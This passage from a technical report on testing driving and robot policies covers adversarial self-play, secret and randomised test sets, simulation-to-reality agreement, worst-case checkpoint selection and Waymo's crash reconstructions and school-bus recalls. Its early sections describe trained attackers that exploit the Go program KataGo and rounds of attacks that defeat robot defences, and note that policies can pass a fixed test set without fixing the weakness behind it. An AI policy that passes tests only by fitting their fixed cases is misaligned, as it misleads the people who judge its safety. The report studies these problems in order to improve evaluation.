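Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In their nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. A curated set is also fixed, so a developer who trains on it may be able to pass it with little computing power and without fixing the underlying weakness.

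### How far weather and traffic resemble an opponent

The Go attackers were trained specifically to beat KataGo, and they could query its network and play many games against a frozen copy. Weather isn't selected to exploit a policy's weaknesses. Suppose a policy fails in a region that rain and ice lead to about once in a million runs. An opponent that knows the region can steer every run into it. A trained attacker's 81% win rate therefore can't be converted into a failure probability on the road.

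The failure to generalize is more relevant to driving. KataGo learned to handle the positions it had practised but not the simple rule behind them. A driving policy trained on a list of icy cut-ins could likewise fail on other icy cut-ins, some of which would eventually occur in ordinary weather.

Traffic lies between the two, because most drivers aren't trying to cause a crash but do adapt. If people learn that a driverless car always yields, they may cut in closer or step out in front of it more often, and cases that were rare when the developer built the set would become common.

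The Go results are a closer guide to what happens when people attack robots deliberately. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports eight rounds of attack and defence on driving software and on a walking robot, both in simulation. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and some later attacks targeted the defences themselves. Each robot had only one such run, on tasks as short as a 3 m walk, so the results are more an illustration than a measurement.

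### Secret, refreshed and random sets

A test organization can keep its cases secret and publish only the scores. Developers then can't train on the cases, and scores stay comparable as long as the set doesn't change. But secrecy doesn't prevent selection bias. A developer who submits 20 equally safe checkpoints and keeps the best would get the same misleadingly good 3% without seeing any cases, so the organization also has to limit submissions. Outsiders can't check whether secret cases are survivable, and developers get little help in finding the cause of a failure.

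Replacing the cases for each test removes the benefit of memorizing them, but makes policies harder to compare. Suppose an old policy fails 10% of cases and a new one fails half of those and no others. Measuring the improvement to a given precision takes about three times as many cases when the two policies face different cases as when they face the same ones. The new cases may also be harder or easier. Zeng and colleagues found that changing one setting in a generator can multiply a planner's failure rate. Running the old policy on the new cases would restore the comparison, if the developer has kept a working copy.

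*Bug2Scenario* (2026) refreshes test cases by taking a scenario in which driving software failed, varying the conditions, and sorting the new runs into those with no failure, those with a different failure, and those with the same root cause. This works well for checking whether a repair fixed the cause or only the original case. It is less suited to finding unrelated faults, such as the Go program KataGo's tendency to give away stones.

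A third option is to publish a hard region and a rule for drawing cases from it, and to draw new cases at random for every test. Scores then differ between tests only because of chance and real changes in the policy. For a policy that fails 10% of the region, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 cases and 1.3 with 500, so comparing scores reliably requires more runs. Developers can train on the region as much as they like, because a policy must handle most of it to do well on new cases.

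This seems the best choice for the main test, and it is the only one of the three that always supports a valid bound on the failure rate within a stated region. The old fixed set is still worth running alongside it, because it can reveal faults even after developers have used its cases many times.

Random draws can still miss narrow failures inside the region, and they never test anything outside it, so developers also need to search for new failures in each version of the policy. Uesato and colleagues used a learned predictor to run such a search, which took minutes on the driving task and a little over an hour on the humanoid.

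## Evidence from physical tests and deployed vehicles

Most of the scores discussed so far came from simulators. To see how such a score can mislead about real use, let p and F be the real exposure and outcome of each case, and let p_sim and F_sim be their simulated counterparts. The error in a simulated failure probability then splits into two sums:

simulated rate − real rate = Σ (p_sim − p) × F_sim + Σ p × (F_sim − F)

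The first sum is the effect of a wrong mix of cases, including dangers the simulator never produces, for which p_sim is zero. The second is the effect of wrong outcomes, which can come from inaccurate physics or simulated road users who react unrealistically. The sums can have opposite signs and cancel, so a simulated rate may match the real one by chance.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, uses the term "outcome preservation" for the requirement that a generated run succeed or fail just as the real run does. If a simulated robot succeeds where the real one would fail, the policy looks better than it is.

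Earlier studies include one simulation with inaccurate physics and another that largely left out a danger. In the J-turn study, the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration averaged more than three times that of either real turn. Prebet and colleagues' first network drove flawlessly in simulated traffic that rarely braked hard, but crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard.

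A developer can look for dangers missing from its driving data by comparing the data with a list of known conflicts. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 conflicts from a large US study of human drivers. People label some ten-second clips, a vision-language model learns to label more, and a small network learns to predict those labels from features that the car's software has already computed. This method can find listed conflicts that are rare in the data with little labeling or computation, but it can't find a danger that isn't on the list.

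### Matching the mix of real crashes

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the other two problems, unrealistic behaviour and a wrong mix of cases, in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*. Their generator, CrashSim, starts from a recorded city scene. A vision-language model, prompted with statistics on real crash types, picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a conflict. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash and adapts its relative motion and timing to the scene.

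In real crashes, emergency responses such as braking made up 32% of the sequence leading to impact. In CrashSim they made up 22%, or only 12% when it ran without the retrieved crashes. Two older generators did worse, and their vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. A planner tested against such vehicles is tested against drivers who, unlike most people, don't try to avoid the crash.

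Peng and colleagues compared the mix of crashes using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. CrashSim's distance from the real mix was 0.093 over five broad categories, so moving 9.3% of its crashes to other categories would make the two match. Without the vision-language model, the distance was 0.281.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five planners on it. On a scale normalized within each metric, the gap between the best and worst planner was 0.58, compared with 0.08 on the original scenes. The set therefore separates planners well, but Peng and colleagues had no road crash rates for the five planners, so they couldn't check whether the differences match how often each one crashes on the road.

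Even a perfect match to the crash mix would not turn a score into a crash rate. A situation's share of human crashes depends on how often it occurs and on how often people fail in it. The relation between a planner's crash rate and the human one is

planner's rate ÷ human rate = Σ (share of human crashes of type j) × (planner's failure rate in type j ÷ human failure rate in type j)

Suppose two types of situation, one rare and one common, each cause half of human crashes. People fail in 1 in 10 of the rare situations and 1 in 10,000 of the common ones. A planner fails in 1 in 20 of the rare situations and 1 in 1,000 of the common ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the planner fails 2.6% of cases and people fail 5.0%, so the planner looks about twice as safe. On the road it would crash about five times as often as people, because it is ten times worse in the common situations.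 The formula also gives no weight to crashes that people never have but an automated car might.

### The same policies in simulation and on robots

A more direct check is to run several policies both in simulation and on hardware, then compare their scores. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's coefficient does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of policy pairs ranked in the same order in both settings minus the share ranked in the opposite order. All three range from −1 to 1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap in success rate to any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps.

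*DREAM* (2026) rebuilt a robot's workspace in simulation and compared three kinds of policy on two tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared four kinds of policy on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared simulated results for five checkpoints with published results on real robots.

| Study | Policies | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|
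| *DREAM* | 3 per task | r = 0.98 and 0.99, no ranking errors |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 | r = 0.91 |
| *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* | 5 | tau = 0.60 |

These figures are less conclusive than they look. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. In *DREAM*, simulated success was also 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. An error of that size matters little for ranking policies but greatly distorts estimates of how often they fail. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time in reality and 85% in simulation, the simulated failure rate is three times the real one. The *WorldComposer* correlation pools tasks and difficulty levels, so part of it may only reflect that hard conditions are hard in both simulation and reality, although *WorldComposer* reports that policy rankings also carried over.

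The third study is the most relevant to curated sets because it also reports results for only the conditions in which a reference succeeds, which is much like limiting a test to survivable cases. Tau stayed at 0.60, so the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs of policies correctly. Random orderings do at least that well 12% of the time. The mean rank violation fell from 0.064 to 0.056, but the 95% interval for the difference was −0.09 to +0.10. Five policies are too few to show whether the selection helped.

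Other comparisons are smaller or less direct. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked one task and found that the same two policies succeeded and the same one failed in both simulation and reality. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a learned simulator and compared their scores with a leaderboard of real-robot results. The two agreed more closely as the number of trials grew.

All of these studies measured average task success. A failure meant an unfinished task, and such failures were common enough to count. None of the studies shows that simulation correctly ranks policies by rare, dangerous failures, and this would be hard to show with a similar experiment on real robots. If one policy fails once in 100 runs and another once in 1,000, there is a 58% chance that both would complete 50 real runs each without a failure. The experiment would then provide no real-world ranking to compare with the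 simulated one.

### Choosing a humanoid's policy by its worst case

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, studied how to choose between checkpoints late in training, when the average reward has levelled off but still fluctuates. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, then tested the same checkpoints in simulation and on the real robot.

Their method assumes that the robot will spend its time in different states in reality than in simulation, and asks how bad the difference could be. Let q(s) be the share of simulated time spent in state s and ψ(s) the reward there. They look for new shares ρ(s) that make the average reward as low as possible without straying too far from q:

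minimize Σ ρ(s) × ψ(s), subject to Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

The number k sets how far the shares may move. If k is small enough that no share would have to go below zero, the solution is

worst-case average = simulated average − √k × standard deviation of the reward

The method therefore penalizes erratic policies. With k = 0.25, a policy with an average reward of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.30 scores 0.85, while a steadier policy with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 scores 0.90 and ranks higher.

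Khor and Weng tested 13 checkpoints stepping in place, and 5 others walking over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs. The table gives Spearman correlations with the real ranking. The first column uses a reward close to the training reward, and the second uses one that covers only torso stability.

| Score used to rank the policies | Stepping in place, 13 policies | Uneven ground, 5 policies |
|---|---|---|
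| Reward during training | Negative | |
| Ordinary simulation | Below 0.25 | −0.3 |
| Simulation with disturbing forces | | −0.3 |
| Simulation with a trained attacker | Below 0.25 | |
| Worst-case estimate | Up to 0.55 | Up to 0.9 |

The attacker is the closest thing in this experiment to a worst-case test. It learned to push each policy's joints and body where that did the most harm. Robustness to these pushes in simulation was a weak predictor of how well a policy walked on a laboratory floor, and the attacker's scores predicted the real ranking slightly less well than ordinary simulation did.

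The worst-case estimate did better, but its high figures are the best results over several values of k, and there is no rule for choosing k in advance. With five policies, 5 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation of 0.9 or more. When Khor and Weng ranked the five with the fuller reward, simulation with disturbing forces matched the real ranking perfectly, so the method could not improve on it.

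The paper also includes a proof that the worst-case estimate always ranks policies at least as reliably as the simulation it starts from. Its first step is the claim that moving weight towards bad states reduces the variance of the reward, which is false when bad states are rare. If a robot is falling in 1% of states and reweighting raises this to 10%, the variance of a fall-or-no-fall score rises from 0.0099 to 0.09. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, which concern average reward.

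When policies are ranked by plain failure rate, the method does not change their order, apart from ties at 100%. If a policy fails with probability f in simulation, its worst-case failure rate is f + √(k × f × (1 − f)), up to a maximum of 1. This rate never falls as f rises. With k = 0.25, for example, failure rates of 1% and 2% become 6% and 9%. The method can improve a ranking only if the score is graded, such as the smallest distance to a collision.

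### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and has published both scenario tests and crash rates. In 2021 it reported simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It reconstructed 72 crashes that fell within the conditions its cars were designed for, then replaced one of the human drivers with its software. This is a fair way to choose cases because the selection did not depend on how well the software handled them.

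In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no crash occurred. This is weak evidence of skill in emergencies, since a car that obeys speed limits and red lights doesn't start many such conflicts. In a harder test of 39 simulations, the software replaced the other driver. It avoided 32 crashes, made 4 less severe and left 3 unchanged.

In 2022 Waymo added a reference model of a human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). Its response time depends on how the conflict unfolds. NIEON avoided 62.5% of reconstructed fatal crashes when placed in the responding role, and the Waymo software avoided 75%. NIEON reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%, and the Waymo software reduced it by 93%. The set was small, and the difference in crashes avoided was one case in eight.

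Waymo used the same reference driver in a broader collision-avoidance programme, which drew scenarios from human crash records, Waymo's own driving data and expert judgement about hazards. Waymo's system had to do at least as well as the reference driver across groups of scenarios, so a single crash did not automatically mean failure.

However well a system does on past human crashes, they cover only part of its risk:

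system's crashes = human crashes it would not avoid + crashes it would have where people drove safely

Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance, and a driving system would avoid eight of them. It would still have the other two, plus any crashes that human drivers would have avoided. A test set built from human crashes contains no information about these new crashes, but scenarios from a company's own test driving can reveal some of them.

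### The skilled driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators use reference drivers to decide which crashes a system should have avoided. The guidance to UN Regulation 157 covers three kinds of motorway conflict: a car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle. The regulation's skilled reference driver takes 0.4 s to recognize a cut-in and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

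At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the gap shrinks by 17.3 m before this driver brakes, by 8.5 m while braking builds up, and by 10.7 m at full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of 36.5 m when the cut-in becomes recognizable. The separate cut-in formula described at the start gives almost the same limit, 34.8 m. Its threshold is 24 m, but the sideways movement must already have been visible for 0.72 s, during which the gap shrinks by 10.8 m.

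Like the formula, the driver model allows some avoidable crashes. On a dry road, it allows those that follow cut-ins at gaps between about 14 m and 36 m. The global rules adopted in June 2026 also use a competent human driver as the standard.

Comparison with a reference driver also covers only part of the driving task. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph at impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if that estimate is right, it compares only how the car and a human would respond once the child appeared, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly.

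### Crash rates and what they can confirm

Waymo's record on the road is consistent with its good scenario results. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as reporting twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, or about 92% fewer. A 2025 company study of 56.7 million driverless miles found the same reduction for pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo researchers, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims are a useful second source because they don't depend on police reports, though company staff took part in that study too.

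This agreement does not validate the scenario set, because validation would require comparing several policies with different scores and checking whether those with better scores had lower crash rates. One company's fleet provides close to a single data point. If the company releases only versions that pass, the deployed versions will all have similar scores, so their crash rates can't show whether a lower score would have meant more crashes.

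A car can also score well on the test set and have a good road record for the same reason, even if that reason has little to do with hard cases. A car that never speeds and has no drunk or phone-distracted driver will avoid many crashes both in the test set and on the road. The two results could therefore agree even if the test set were poor at detecting a late reaction to a cut-in.

Software changes also limit what can be learned from road data. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, a software version used for seven weeks would cover about 14 million miles. If it had no crashes of a given type, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be about one per 4.7 million miles. That limit is useful for common injuries but much less so for deaths, which occur roughly once every 80 million miles on US roads. Combining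 the miles of many versions gives a tighter limit only if the versions are equally safe.

### School buses and a software update

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach (Claims Journal, 2025).

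Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a different cause for a series of later incidents. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. The first known case was on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo sent a fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

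Waymo writes that the fix followed "successful validation", but it does not describe that validation or the tests of the August release. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for every test and simulation related to the behaviour, and for the number of times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. In Waymo's public reply in the separate investigation of the Santa Monica collision, the answer to the same question about tests is blank. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the August release was tested with stopped school buses, or how it performed.

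Going by the company's account, a test that counted only collisions would have passed every one of these runs. So would a test that ended once the car had stopped, because the error came afterwards. A test set built from the failures of earlier versions would have contained no example of the fault, since Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August release.

NHTSA's question about encounters matters because the number of violations alone doesn't give a failure rate. At two million miles a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The citation rate per stopped bus would be 1.2% if the fleet met 1,000 of them in that time, and 0.012% if it met 100,000. Counting uncited violations would raise both figures.

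### After the fix

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Three days after the update was complete, the Texas school district Austin ISD sent a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), in which it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the total had reached 24 by late January.

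In one of these later incidents, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, who have not yet determined the cause. To cover this kind of failure, a test has to include wrong answers from the assistant.

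The human drivers on that road also show how much a safety judgment depends on the choice of reference driver. A system could break the law less often than the average driver and still break it regularly, but the school district wanted the cars to stop every time.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued, but violations may still have become less frequent, because the count may cover a much longer period after the fix than before it. For example, if violations fell from six a month to two, there would be 12 in the two months before the fix and 20 in the ten months after it. NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo says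 it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned dangers that do not depend on how another driver behaves, so a list of conflicts between vehicles would omit them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A recall notice from NHTSA covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software for the second problem, which reduces exposure to such zones but does not change how the policy behaves in them.
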